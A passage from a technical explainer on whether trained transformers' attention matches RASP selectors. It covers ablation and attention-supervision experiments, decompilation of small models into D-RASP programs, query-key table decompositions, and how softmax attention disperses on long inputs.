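The programs for double histogram and most frequent have a similar problem. Both mark the first occurrence of each letter by selecting earlier copies of it and checking whether there are any. A first occurrence has no earlier copies, so its row in the selector is empty. In a random string of 50 letters from an alphabet of 26, about 22 of the rows are empty. The "no" for these tasks would be more informative if the programs specified where attention should go in those rows.

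Empty rows can't explain every mismatch. In the Dyck-1 program, each position first attends evenly to itself and all earlier positions to work out the balance of opening and closing brackets, then attends to the same positions again to check whether the balance was ever negative. Every row selects at least one position, but the trained models' attention patterns still didn't match the selectors.

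### Removing layers and heads

Weiss and colleagues then trained smaller models to see whether the tasks needed as many layers and heads as the programs use. The table gives average test accuracies in percent. A dash marks a model that would have had no layers or no heads. The histogram row is for the version without a BOS token.

| Task | Program's size | One head fewer per layer | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
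|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.9 | – | 23.1 | 41.2 |
| Histogram | 99.9 | 91.9 | – | – |
| Double histogram | 99.0 | 73.5 | 40.5 | 83.5 |
| Sort | 99.8 | – | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Most frequent | 93.9 | 92.1 | 84.0 | 90.2 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.3 | – | 96.9 | 96.4 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.7 | – | 98.8 | 94.1 |

The last column is there to check that accuracy falls because of the missing layer, not because the model has fewer heads overall. The models in that column also have embeddings twice as large, so that each head keeps its width.

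The transformer clearly needs a second layer to learn the reverse task. The talk slides give a similar result, with 99.6% accuracy for two layers after 20 epochs and 39.6% for one layer after 50. This fits the order of steps in the program and, unlike the heatmaps, doesn't have to be judged by eye.

But a drop in accuracy supports any algorithm that needs two steps, not only the program. For double histogram, for example, removing a layer reduces accuracy from 99.0% to 40.5%, so the program's depth looks right, yet the attention of the full-size models didn't match the program's selectors.

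Sort is the main exception. The program first counts how many tokens should come before each token, which gives that token's place in the sorted string. The second head then moves each token to its place. The second step depends on the first, so the program needs two layers. The one-layer models still averaged 99.0%, and with twice the heads they did slightly better than the full-size models.

When Weiss and colleagues drew the attention of the one-layer models, it was relatively uniform. They interpret this as a form of bucket sort, which counts how often each letter occurs and then writes out the letters in order. It works like this on "§cbac":

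1. Every position attends equally to all five tokens. The average tells it that § makes up 1/5 of the input, a 1/5, b 1/5 and c 2/5.
2. There is exactly one §, so dividing by its share gives the counts: one a, one b and two c's.
3. The running totals are 1 for a, 2 for b and 4 for c. Each position after the § outputs the first letter whose total is at least its own index, so position 1 outputs a, position 2 outputs b, and positions 3 and 4 output c.

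Steps 2 and 3 involve only one position at a time, so the MLP can do them. The method works because the alphabet is limited to 100 tokens, so the model has to store only 100 frequencies in a vector of 256 numbers. The RASP program can sort tokens from an alphabet of any size.

Bucket sort can also be written in RASP, with one uniform selector and a separate `aggregate` for each letter. Because the aggregates share a selector, they fit into one head in one layer. The uniform attention is therefore evidence against the program Weiss and colleagues wrote, not against RASP as a description of the model. It also shows why starting from a handwritten program is risky, since somebody has to think of the right one. Huang and colleagues avoid this risk by decompiling the trained model into RASP.

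The evidence for bucket sort is indirect. Bucket sort predicts uniform attention, but Weiss and colleagues didn't check whether the head moves letter frequencies or whether the MLP computes running totals. They also say that the attention of the two-layer sort models didn't match, but don't describe it further.

### Training the attention patterns directly

In the remaining experiment, Weiss and colleagues tested whether a transformer can run the programs at all. They trained one model each for double histogram, sort and most frequent, adding a squared-error loss on the model's attention patterns. Training lasted 250 epochs instead of 100, although the models reached high accuracy much earlier.

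| Task | Output loss only, best of four | With attention loss, one model |
|---|---|---|
| Double histogram | 99.58%, no match | 99.9%, similar patterns |
| Sort | 99.96%, no match | 99.0%, similar patterns |
| Most frequent | 95.99%, no match | 99.9%, similar patterns |

The most useful comparison is between the two kinds of double histogram model. Both have two layers with two heads each and solve the task almost perfectly, but only the kind trained on the program's attention patterns attends as the program does, so you can't distinguish them by accuracy.

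The attention loss directly rewards matching the selectors, so a match after training is expected. The experiment shows that a network of this size can implement the program. Some query and key weights produce roughly these patterns, including patterns in later layers that depend on earlier results, and a model with those weights can still give the right answers. The best evidence on whether ordinary training finds such weights comes from the models trained on outputs alone, which ended up with other patterns on these three tasks.

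It isn't clear that the program's patterns make the tasks easier to learn. Results on the most frequent task improved by four percentage points, but training also ran for two and a half times as many epochs. On sort, the error rate rose from 0.04% to 1% despite longer training and a smaller alphabet of 52 tokens. This could be because the unsupervised models had found a method better suited to a limited alphabet, but with one supervised model per task, it could also be chance.

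The supervised models also had extra heads whose attention the loss did not constrain. The program for most frequent needs two heads in the first layer and one in each of the other two, but the model had two in every layer, so two of its six heads could attend anywhere. The double histogram model had one extra head. These extra heads may have contributed to the answers. To rule that out, Weiss and colleagues would have had to remove them and measure the accuracy again.

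### Later models for reversing and sorting

The RASP program can reverse strings of any length, but these experiments did not test whether the reversal model generalises to lengths outside the training range, because the test strings had the same range of lengths as the training strings.

Zavoral and colleagues tested this by training sequence-to-sequence models with one layer and one head to reverse strings of a's and b's. These models generate the answer one token at a time. The training strings had either 21 to 30 letters or 31 to 40, and accuracy was perfect or nearly so within the trained range. The one-layer models above failed at a harder task, in which they had to handle every length up to 100 and an alphabet of 100 letters, and produce the whole answer at once.

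Outside the trained range, the reversal models failed on both shorter and longer strings. Models trained to copy a string did better. On longer strings they typically stopped too early, but their output up to that point was mostly correct, whereas the reversal models' output was wrong from the start. Zavoral and colleagues suggest that the attention needed for reversal may depend heavily on string length and be hard to learn from a narrow range of lengths. They didn't compare attention patterns with selectors, and they had not yet finished training the deeper models that the RASP program requires. A head can resemble `flip` on the training lengths without matching it on other lengths, so a comparison should include strings longer than any in the training set.

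Qi and Zhong studied sorting in one-layer, one-head models that take a list of ten digits and write it out in order, and they say they can explain the models' behaviour completely. These models have no MLP, so they can't turn letter counts into an answer in the way described for "§cbac". One layer and one head can evidently sort a short list by at least two methods, neither of which is the two-layer program that Weiss and colleagues wrote.

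## Can the matching rule be read from the query and key weights?

An attention heatmap shows where a head attends on one input, but different matching rules can produce the same heatmap. On "abc", a head that attends to copies of the current token and a head that always attends to its own position both produce a bright diagonal. An input with a repeated letter would distinguish them, and so would the weights. The query-key matrix doesn't change from one input to the next, so the rule must lie in that matrix and the vectors it multiplies. In small models, researchers have read such rules off the weights and written them out as programs.

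### Four tables in a first-layer head

Consider a model that adds a position vector to each token vector. Before the first layer, the running vector at position $i$ is $x_i = e_{t_i} + p_i$, where $e_{t_i}$ is the vector for the token at that position and $p_i$ is the vector for the position itself. The attention logit $x_i W_{QK} x_j^T$ then has four terms:

$$\ell_{ij} = e_{t_i} W_{QK}\, e_{t_j}^T + e_{t_i} W_{QK}\, p_j^T + p_i W_{QK}\, e_{t_j}^T + p_i W_{QK}\, p_j^T$$

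If we stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix $E$ and the position vectors as the rows of a matrix $P$, each term becomes an entry in a table that depends only on the weights.

| Table | Query side | Key side | A rule it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E\, W_{QK} E^T$ | token | token | Read from copies of the current token |
| $E\, W_{QK} P^T$ | token | position | A separator token reads from position 0 |
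| $P\, W_{QK} E^T$ | position | token | Position 5 reads from commas |
| $P\, W_{QK} P^T$ | position | position | Read from the preceding position |

For 26 letters and 100 positions, the four tables have 15,876 entries in total. These entries determine the head's logits on every string of up to 100 letters.

This makes it possible to rule out some selectors without running the model. For example, the selector `flip` reads from the mirrored position. On "hey", position 1 has to read from itself, so its logit for key 1 must be higher than its logit for key 2. On a four-letter string, position 1 has to read from position 2, so its logit for key 2 must be higher. If the letters are random, only the position-position table could produce this difference, but its entries are the same for both strings. Therefore, no first-layer head of this kind can follow `flip` on strings of different lengths.

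The four terms are summed, so reading one table alone is risky. A clean same-token table has little effect if the entries in the position-position table are ten times as large. The division into tables is also partly arbitrary, because adding a fixed vector to every token vector and subtracting it from every position vector changes the tables but leaves the running vectors unchanged. This can move a general preference for the key "a", for example, from the token-token table to the position-token table.

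### A same-token rule for three tokens

Suppose the alphabet is a, b and c, the token-token table is 5 times the identity matrix, and the other three tables are zero.

| Query token | Key a | Key b | Key c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

On "aba", without a causal mask, the logits for the first a are (5, 0, 5). Softmax gives weights of about (0.498, 0.003, 0.498), close to the same-token selector's target of (1/2, 0, 1/2). The logits for b are (0, 5, 0), and b puts 0.987 of its weight on itself. On "abc", every position puts 0.987 of its weight on itself, producing the ambiguous diagonal. A head with 5 times the identity in its position-position table would produce the same heatmap on "abc", but the difference would be easy to see in the tables.

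Now add 7 to every entry in the row for query a, so that the row becomes (12, 7, 7). The logits for the first a in "aba" become (12, 7, 12). Softmax exponentiates them, which multiplies every term in the row by $e^7$, and then divides by a sum that also contains the factor $e^7$:

$$\frac{e^{12}}{e^{12} + e^{7} + e^{12}} = \frac{e^{5}}{e^{5} + 1 + e^{5}} \approx 0.498$$

The attention pattern does not change, but in a picture of the table, the whole row for a is now bright, as if a attended strongly to everything.

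Adding 7 to a column, which is a term that depends only on the key, does change the pattern. If every query gets 7 more for the key a, the logits for b in "aba" become (7, 5, 7), and b puts 94% of its weight on the two a's. Because a term that depends only on the query has no effect, it is sensible to subtract each row's average before displaying a query-key table. Huang and colleagues centre the scores for each query in the same way when they inspect a matrix by hand.

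### Multiplying along paths in deeper layers

The running vectors that feed into a second-layer head also contain the first layer's output. If the first layer has one head, the running vector at each position has four parts besides the MLP's output: its own token, its own position, the tokens the head moved there, and the positions the head moved there. A logit in the second layer therefore has 16 terms, or 25 with the MLP's output as a fifth part.

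Each term still has a table, which comes from multiplying the matrices along the path. For a query that uses its own token and a key that uses a token the first head moved there, the table is

$$E\; W_{QK}^{(2)} \left(E\; W_{OV}^{(1)}\right)^T$$

where the superscripts give the layer. Suppose this table is 5 times the identity. If the first-layer head attends to the preceding position, then each key holds the token before it, and the table gives the induction selector. If the first-layer head attended to position 0 instead, every key would hold the same first token, and the same table would pick out nothing. One therefore has to work from the bottom up, because a table in layer two only has a meaning once it is clear what the heads in layer one move.

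Paths through an MLP are harder to read because an MLP isn't a matrix. To tabulate its output by token or position, someone must first work out what function it computes.

### D-RASP and the exact translation

Huang and colleagues build their decompiler on this expansion. Its output language is D-RASP, short for Decompiled RASP, the dialect with real-valued selectors. The two starting variables, `token` and `pos`, represent the token and position at each place in the string as one-hot vectors, which are all zeros except for a single 1. The attention part of a one-layer, one-head transformer looks like this:

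```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token, op=A1)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos,   op=A2)
s3 = select(q=pos,   k=token, op=A3)
s4 = select(q=pos,   k=pos,   op=A4)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
```

The matrices A1 to A4 are the four tables. The `aggregate` operation adds its selectors together, then applies a causally masked softmax. Other selectors depend only on the key, but none depend only on the query, because they would not change the softmax output. As in ordinary RASP, elementwise operations represent MLPs, and `project` turns variables into scores for the next token.

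Adding selectors works as a soft version of "and". Huang and colleagues decompiled a model that copies strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice. In the program from one of its checkpoints, one selector favours keys whose preceding token matches the query's own token. Another favours keys for which the token two places back matches the query's preceding token. A key that meets both conditions gets the highest total, so the head attends most to the token right after the earlier occurrence of the current pair.

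D-RASP can express more than the RASP dialects with uniform averaging, but Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted part of it is no more powerful than C-RASP, a dialect based on counting. Programs in this part don't use `pos`, they round intermediate results to a fixed precision, and every matrix entry is the logarithm of a positive rational number or minus infinity. This matters because earlier theoretical work connects C-RASP programs with length generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on inputs longer than those in training.

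The translation from weights to D-RASP is exact under one assumption. Before each attention part and each MLP, a GPT-2-style model normalises the running vector, which includes dividing it by the standard deviation of its entries. That divisor depends on everything in the vector, so the terms of a logit depend on one another. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor with negligible change to the model's behaviour. They prove that if the replacement is exact, a D-RASP program with the same outputs exists, and they give the formulas for computing it from the weights.

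The program is exact but far too long. For a model with one layer and four heads, the count goes as follows:

1. Each head gets four selectors and two aggregates, which makes 24 lines for four heads.
2. There are now ten variables, the two original ones and two from each head. The MLP, split into one function per variable, adds ten lines and ten more variables.
3. Each of the 20 variables gets a `project` line. A bias and the final prediction bring the total to 56.

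In the next layer, each head would need 400 selectors instead of four, one for every pair of the 20 variables. With four layers of four heads, the program has 16,201,616 lines, and more than 99% of them are selectors.

### Pruning and simplifying the program

To make the program readable, Huang and colleagues remove everything the model's output doesn't depend on, without ever writing out the full program. They start with whole heads and MLPs, put a trainable gate on every connection between them, and replace the signal on a closed connection with a learned constant that is the same at every position and on every input. Training aims to keep the pruned model's predictions close to the original's while leaving as few gates open as possible. They then split the surviving connections into separate paths and prune those, and finally split each head's logits into individual selectors and prune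 those. The same training also sets the constants that replace the normalisation divisors.

Huang and colleagues next compare the remaining matrices with a small library of simple ones, called primitives. The library includes the identity matrix (key equals query), the shifted identity (key is one before the query), a matrix for every second or third position, matrices that favour early or late keys, and one that sends all attention to a special token such as BOS. They multiply the primitives by 10,000 so that softmax attention becomes almost hard, and accept a primitive if the program keeps at least 95% of the match accuracy it had after pruning. If no primitive fits, they push the entries of the learned matrix towards zero and towards whole numbers, and leave the interpretation to the reader. They run a similar search for MLPs with a separate list of functions.

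Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, and they keep the shortest program that reaches this threshold. This is strict for long answers, because if mismatches were independent, a program would have to agree with the model on about 99.8% of individual tokens to match 90% of 50-token answers. But match accuracy compares outputs, not attention patterns. Before any simplification, the selectors are the model's own query-key products, so their patterns follow from the weights. After a primitive replaces a learned matrix, the evidence for the new selector is that the outputs still agree.

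### Which models can be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. For each formal language, the model had to predict at each position which symbols could come next.

| | Tasks with a length-generalising model | Of these, decompiled | Tasks without one | Of these, decompiled |
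|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The largest reduction was for finding the most frequent letter in a string. Two models, one with a single layer and one with four, started from 56 and 16,201,616 lines, and both ended up with the same three:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
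```

The empty list of selectors means uniform attention, so `a1` holds the share of each letter so far. The letter with the largest share gets the highest score. The program needs only one of the four-layer model's 16 heads, and that head doesn't compare queries with keys.

The contrast between models that generalise and models that don't also appears between models trained on the same task. Two models trained to count from one number to another both scored 100% on the training lengths. Decompilation succeeded for the one that still scored 99.3% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens and failed for the one that scored 0% on them.

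The three algorithmic tasks on which no model generalised are weaker evidence. They were copying strings with repeated tokens, parity (whether a string has an even number of 1s) and binary addition. The addition model got only half of its answers right even on the training lengths, so it had hardly learned an algorithm.

Some of the failures may also come from requiring the program to match the model on long inputs, where the model's answers are wrong and perhaps erratic. Huang and colleagues tested this on six models that were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed on inputs of more than 100 tokens. When they required a match only up to length 50, three of the six became decompilable.

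For these comparisons, Huang and colleagues kept only the model that generalised best on each task. They also trained ten models with different random seeds for each of the eight tasks, and among these the link between generalising and being decompilable is weaker. A model counts as generalising here if its accuracy is above 90% on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Task | Generalising models, of 10 | Decompiled models, of 10 | Different programs |
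|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, unique tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Reverse, unique tokens | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Copy, unique pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Decompilation failed for three of the ten models that generalised on copying strings with unique pairs, but it produced programs for two interleaved-majority models that did not generalise. The learned rule can also vary between seeds. Between models with the same pruned structure, the correlation of learned matrices averaged 0.96 for sorting but only 0.67 for reversal.

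The headline counts somewhat overstate how often attention follows a readable matching rule. At least three of the nine programs for formal languages contain no attention. The language $(10)^*$, for instance, doesn't require it because the current symbol alone determines what may come next. Across all the programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the selectors. The rest are learned matrices that a person still has to inspect and describe.

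### Copying: two selectors that fit primitives

The clearest success is a two-layer model with one head per layer that copies a list of numbers without repetitions. Its input has the form "BOS 7 3 9 SEP", and it continues with "7 3 9 EOS", where SEP is a separator and EOS marks the end. Apart from the handling of special tokens, the extracted program uses these lines for attention:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
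a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=a1, op=(k==q))
a2 = aggregate(s=s2, v=token)
```

Suppose the model has already produced the 7 and the 3 and has to output the 9.

1. The first selector makes each position read from the one before it, so `a1` stores the preceding token everywhere. At the position of the 9, `a1` is 3.
2. The second selector compares the current token, 3, with `a1` at every earlier position. Only the position of the 9 matches.
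3. The head copies the token at that position, 9, into `a2`, and the program outputs it.

Separate entries for the special tokens make the model start with the first number after SEP, and a bias towards EOS ends the copy when there is nothing left to retrieve. In their plain-language account, Huang and colleagues call this a classic induction head. Nobody had to propose this program first. The learned matrices show the same diagonal and shifted diagonal, though less cleanly, before the primitives replace them, so the pattern did not come from the library of primitives. The finished program matches the model on 94% of inputs.

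The reversal models, which read a list of unique numbers and write it out backwards, show why it helps to have the matrices as well as the heatmaps. In the program from a four-layer model, a head in the first layer stores the preceding token at each position. A later head uses a same-token selector to find the current number's earlier occurrence and fetch the token stored there. After "BOS 7 3 9 SEP 9", the current token is 9 and its earlier occurrence stores a 3, so the model outputs 3. As the output moves forwards, the earlier occurrences move backwards through the list, so this rule predicts a reversed diagonal in that part of the heatmap, as a mirrored-position rule would. The program's identity matrix on `token` shows that the head is matching tokens.

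### Sorting: a selector that fits no primitive

The sorting model has one layer and one head. Given "BOS 10 15 4 9 SEP", it outputs "4 9 10 15 EOS". Its only selector compares tokens with tokens. No primitive could replace the learned matrix, but the matrix is still easy to describe. In the row for a query number, the scores are highest for keys slightly larger than the query and lower for keys further above it. For SEP, the smallest number in the list scores highest.

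To see how this sorts a list, suppose a key's score falls by 1 for each unit it exceeds the query, and keys that aren't larger than the query have scores too low to matter. After the model has written 4, the larger keys are 9, 10 and 15, with scores of −5, −6 and −11. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.002. The head outputs a mixture that is mostly 9, and the MLP picks out 9 because it has the largest weight. When the current number is the largest in the list, attention spreads out, and the MLP turns the resulting mixture into EOS.

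A true/false selector could not express this rule without help from earlier layers, because whether a number is the smallest of the larger ones depends on the other keys. The same is true of the reversal model's attention to the last position. Scored against "next larger number", the made-up row above would have a total variation distance of 0.27, even though the model produces the right answer with its attention unchanged.

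The model sorts by repeatedly finding the next larger number, which suits a model that outputs one token at a time. Unlike the sorting methods in the first RASP experiments, this method involves no counting. The program's match accuracy fell from 95% to 90% in the last simplification steps, which leaves it at the threshold.

Other pruned programs met the 90% criterion but fell below it when primitives replaced their learned components. One for the interleaved majorities went from 92% to 80%, and one for counting went from 94% to 86%. The versions in the paper are the tidier ones with primitives.

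### What the method can't reach

Five formal languages had models that scored 100% at every length but could not be decompiled, because a constant could not replace the normalisation divisor. This fits the theory for one of them, $\{0,1,2\}^*02^*$, which has no C-RASP program. It is harder to explain in this way why Huang and colleagues decompiled models for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve levels deep, but not the model for three levels. The program for four levels computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS under uniform attention, and checks them against a threshold. Changing the threshold should give a program for three levels, so a short program exists, and either this model doesn't use one or the method missed it. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence that a model has no simple rule.

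A successful extraction shows that the program is sufficient to reproduce the model's outputs, not that it is the only possible description. The result usually doesn't depend much on pruning strength. For 10 of 21 models, all the pruning runs with more than 90% match accuracy led to the same program, and for 17 of the 21, the programs differed only by added or removed parts. How long the model has trained can matter more. At one checkpoint, the program for the model that copies strings with unique pairs used only attention. By the end of training, it relied on an MLP that combines three neighbouring tokens, although the model's accuracy had hardly changed.

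The method also assumes that the model adds position vectors to its token vectors (absolute positions). Many current language models instead use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score for two tokens then depends on the distance between them, so a first-layer head has a separate token-token table for each distance.

Huang and colleagues tested no language models. In their conference slides, they say a language model as a whole probably can't be decompiled into a short program but may contain short subprograms.

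### Splitting query-key scores in language models

For a language model, a table with a row and a column for every token would have billions of entries, and heads in middle layers mostly compare things other than tokens and positions. Recent work therefore expands the logits in terms of features, which are directions in the running vector that stand for something recognisable, such as "first name". Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each running vector as a sum of a few of these directions.

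*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes the attention score as a sum over pairs of query and key features, plus terms that depend only on the query, terms that depend only on the key, and a constant. Softmax cancels the query-only terms and the constant, so only the feature pairs and the key-only terms need to be explained.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, apply such an expansion to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends at "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The heads they examined combined a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles, whereas an induction rule would look for a token that came after "Aunt". When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of these heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic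 names for aunts. With "Aunt Mary Sue", they also found a term that matches "Mary" with "token after Mary", which is much closer to the RASP selector. The heads seem to add several selectors together, including exact token matching.

It isn't clear how short such a description can be. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), which looks for simple rules in GPT-2 small, points out that the number of feature pairs that may affect an attention score grows with the square of the number of features. A rule based on one pair can then miss how the positive and negative terms balance.

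In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) start from a hypothesis about which property an attention head compares. They collect query-key pairs that agree on that property and pairs that differ on it, with everything else held the same. They average the products of query and key vectors within each group, and the difference between the averages shows which directions the head uses to compare the property. In a toy task with known properties, the method found the right number of directions as long as the head had enough dimensions to keep the properties apart. With too few dimensions, the properties shared directions and the method could not separate them. They also used the method to find directions for semantic categories in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. A RASP selector could serve as the hypothesis,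 since it already marks each pair of positions as true or false.

All these methods examine one head at a time, or a chosen set of heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits the attention weights into components and reports that these usually span several heads, so the table for one head may contain only part of a rule.

Even a complete list of terms for one pair of positions doesn't explain an attention weight, because the softmax makes the weight depend on the scores for other positions too. Kamath and colleagues note that a head may attend to "Sally" partly because its scores for other tokens are low. They have those scores, including the negative terms, but still have to search through them by hand.

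## When does soft attention count as a hard selector?

A softmax head matches its target pattern more closely when the selected logits are much larger than the others and when there are fewer others. A head with the same query and key weights can therefore match a selector closely on short strings but not on long ones.

### The weight on the selected positions

Suppose a row has $n$ unmasked positions, the selector picks $k$ of them, and the selected logits all exceed the others by a gap $g$. After softmax exponentiates the logits, each selected position counts $e^g$ times as much as an unselected one. The total weight on the selected positions is therefore

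$$w = \frac{k e^g}{k e^g + n - k}$$

| | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ | $n = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position selected, gap 5 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| One position selected, gap 10 | 0.9996 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| A tenth of the positions selected, gap 5 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

In the first row, the total variation distance from the target rises from 0.06 to 0.87 even though the head's rule doesn't change, so a head that matches the target at one length may not match it at another.

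The last row shows that this problem mostly affects selectors that pick a fixed number of positions, like `flip`. On random strings from a 26-letter alphabet, the same-token selector picks about 1/26 of the positions at any length, so a gap of 5 gives those positions a total weight of about 0.86 even on long strings.

Solving the formula for the gap gives

$$g = \ln \frac{w\,(n-k)}{(1-w)\,k}$$

Keeping 99% of the weight on a single position requires a gap of 6.8 for ten positions, 9.2 for 100 and 11.5 for 1,000. Every tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3 to the gap.

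The same formula converts a measured weight into a gap, which is useful to report next to the score. A head with a weight of 0.94 at length 10 has a gap of about 5. If the gap is constant, the weight should fall to about 0.60 at length 100. If the weight stays at 0.94, the gap has grown to 7.3, and the head's logits must depend on something besides the selector's true/false condition.

### Why attention spreads out on long inputs

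Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this loss of focus is unavoidable in a large class of transformers. If all the logits in a row of $n$ positions lie within a range of width $\delta$, no position can get more than $e^\delta/n$ of the weight, and this bound goes to zero as $n$ grows.

They then show that such a range exists whenever the inputs come from a finite set and the model consists only of softmax attention and continuous MLPs. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which can't lie outside the region spanned by the vectors it averages, and a continuous function maps a bounded region of this kind to another bounded region. The vectors, and therefore the logits, stay within fixed limits however long the input is.

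They also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. On sets of 16, the head attended sharply to the right item and the model was 98.6% accurate. Accuracy fell to 94.3% for 64 items, 81.3% for 256, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384, while the attention became closer to uniform. The decline is gradual, so there is no clear length at which the head stops being a selector.

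The theorem doesn't determine how soon this happens in a language model, because that depends on $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models. The range of the logits averaged 5.69 over the heads of the 2B model and 5.82 over those of the 7B model. A head with a range of 5.69 can put at most 7% of its weight on one of 4,000 positions, even if all the other logits are at the bottom of the range. Some heads had much wider ranges, up to 14.78 in the smaller model and 32.74 in the larger one, and a range of 14.78 lets a head put 99.8% of its weight on one position. So a few heads could act as single-position selectors over the whole file, but an average head could not.

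### Keeping the gap ahead of the length

In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024), Yang, Chiang and colleagues study what soft attention needs to imitate hard attention at every input length. They start from a limit that Michael Hahn proved in 2020. If a soft-attention transformer has fixed parameters, bounded position vectors and operations that can't amplify small differences without limit, changing one input token changes any output by at most an amount proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the input length. A hard-attention head can change its output completely when one token changes, so an exact imitation has to violate one of these conditions.

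One way is to multiply the logits by a factor that grows with the length, which is the same as lowering the softmax temperature. Yang and colleagues prove that the factor needed is of order

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{n\,x_{\max}}{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the smallest difference between the best score in a row and the next-best distinct score, and $x_{\max}$ is the largest entry in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). If $\gamma$ and $x_{\max}$ are constant, the factor grows like $\log n$, as the weight formula suggests. But $\gamma$ often shrinks with length. If a model represents position $i$ as $i/n$, for example, neighbouring positions differ by only $1/n$. For S-RASP, a variant of RASP for functions from strings to strings, the guarantee requires a factor of about $n^3 \log n$. That is a worst-case bound, and a particular program may need much less.

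Another way is to use position vectors that grow without limit. To read from position $t$, a head can give key $j$ the logit $\gamma(2tj - j^2)$. This differs from $-\gamma(j-t)^2$ only by a term that is the same for every key, so the softmax weights are the same. The logits of $t$'s immediate neighbours are $\gamma$ below the peak, those of the next positions $4\gamma$, then $9\gamma$. With $\gamma = 5$, position $t$ gets at least 0.987 of the weight at any length, because distant positions add almost nothing to the softmax sum. A head could implement `flip` by setting $t$ to the mirrored position. But the keys must contain $j^2$, so their entries grow with the length, and the dispersion theorem no longer applies. A model that has learned position vectors only for lengths up to 100 may approximate this curve up to 100, but nothing in its training would make it follow the curve beyond that.

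A head doesn't always need a weight close to 1 to act as a hard selector. If a program moves a true/false value coded as 1 or 0, the next MLP can round values of at most 1/4 to 0 and values of at least 3/4 to 1. Yang and colleagues use this to stop errors from accumulating over layers. With a gap of 5 and one selected position, the weight stays above 3/4 up to a length of 50, so the head is effectively hard up to that length. When a program moves averages instead, rounding can't remove the error because the values don't come from a small fixed set.

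Several researchers have changed the temperature in practice. Veličković and colleagues sharpened their trained model's attention whenever it was too spread out, which raised accuracy on 1,024 items only from 53.8% to 57.7%. Yang and colleagues cite two experiments, from 2022 and 2025, in which multiplying the logits by a factor proportional to $\log n$ improved length generalisation. *Learning to Focus* (2025) lets each layer compute its own temperature from the average of its inputs. It keeps the temperature within fixed limits because performance suffered when the temperature drifted too far. In such a model, the query-key tables alone don't determine the attention pattern, so a comparison with a selector has to use the attention weights after the temperature is applied.

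### One best position or an equal share

"Hard attention" has two meanings, which give different attention patterns when several positions tie for the highest score. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on one of the tied positions, either the leftmost or the rightmost. Average-hard attention, also called saturated attention, divides the weight equally among them. For the scores (2, 5, 5, 1), the rightmost version of unique-hard attention gives (0, 0, 1, 0) and average-hard attention gives (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0).

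RASP's `aggregate` corresponds to average-hard attention, with a score of 1 for selected positions and 0 for the rest. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) also defines a weaker form, in which each head attends either to a single position or uniformly to the whole input. This form covers `flip` and the uniform selector for `length`, but not a same-token selector that picks two positions out of five.

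The induction selector picks every position whose preceding token equals the current one. On "xyxzx", the last x selects both the y and the z, so the RASP target puts a weight of 1/2 on each. A head that reads only from the most recent match puts all its attention on the z, which gives it a total variation distance of 0.5 from that target. Many people would still call it an induction head.

A true/false selector can't pick out "the most recent match" directly, for the same reason it can't pick out the last position of a string. The `select_best` operation that Weiss and colleagues propose can do both. It combines a selector with a matrix of numerical scores and keeps the highest-scoring selected position in each row, leaving empty rows empty. For example, if a row selects positions 0 and 1 and its scores are (0, 1, 2), position 1 remains, because the selector has already excluded position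 2 despite its higher score.

One example is matching brackets, where each closing bracket has to find its opening bracket, the last one before it at the same depth. An ordinary RASP program first has to number the brackets at each depth. `select_best` makes this step unnecessary, which saves a layer and two heads. It also describes the decompiled sorting model, whose head favours the next larger number, better than a true/false selector does.

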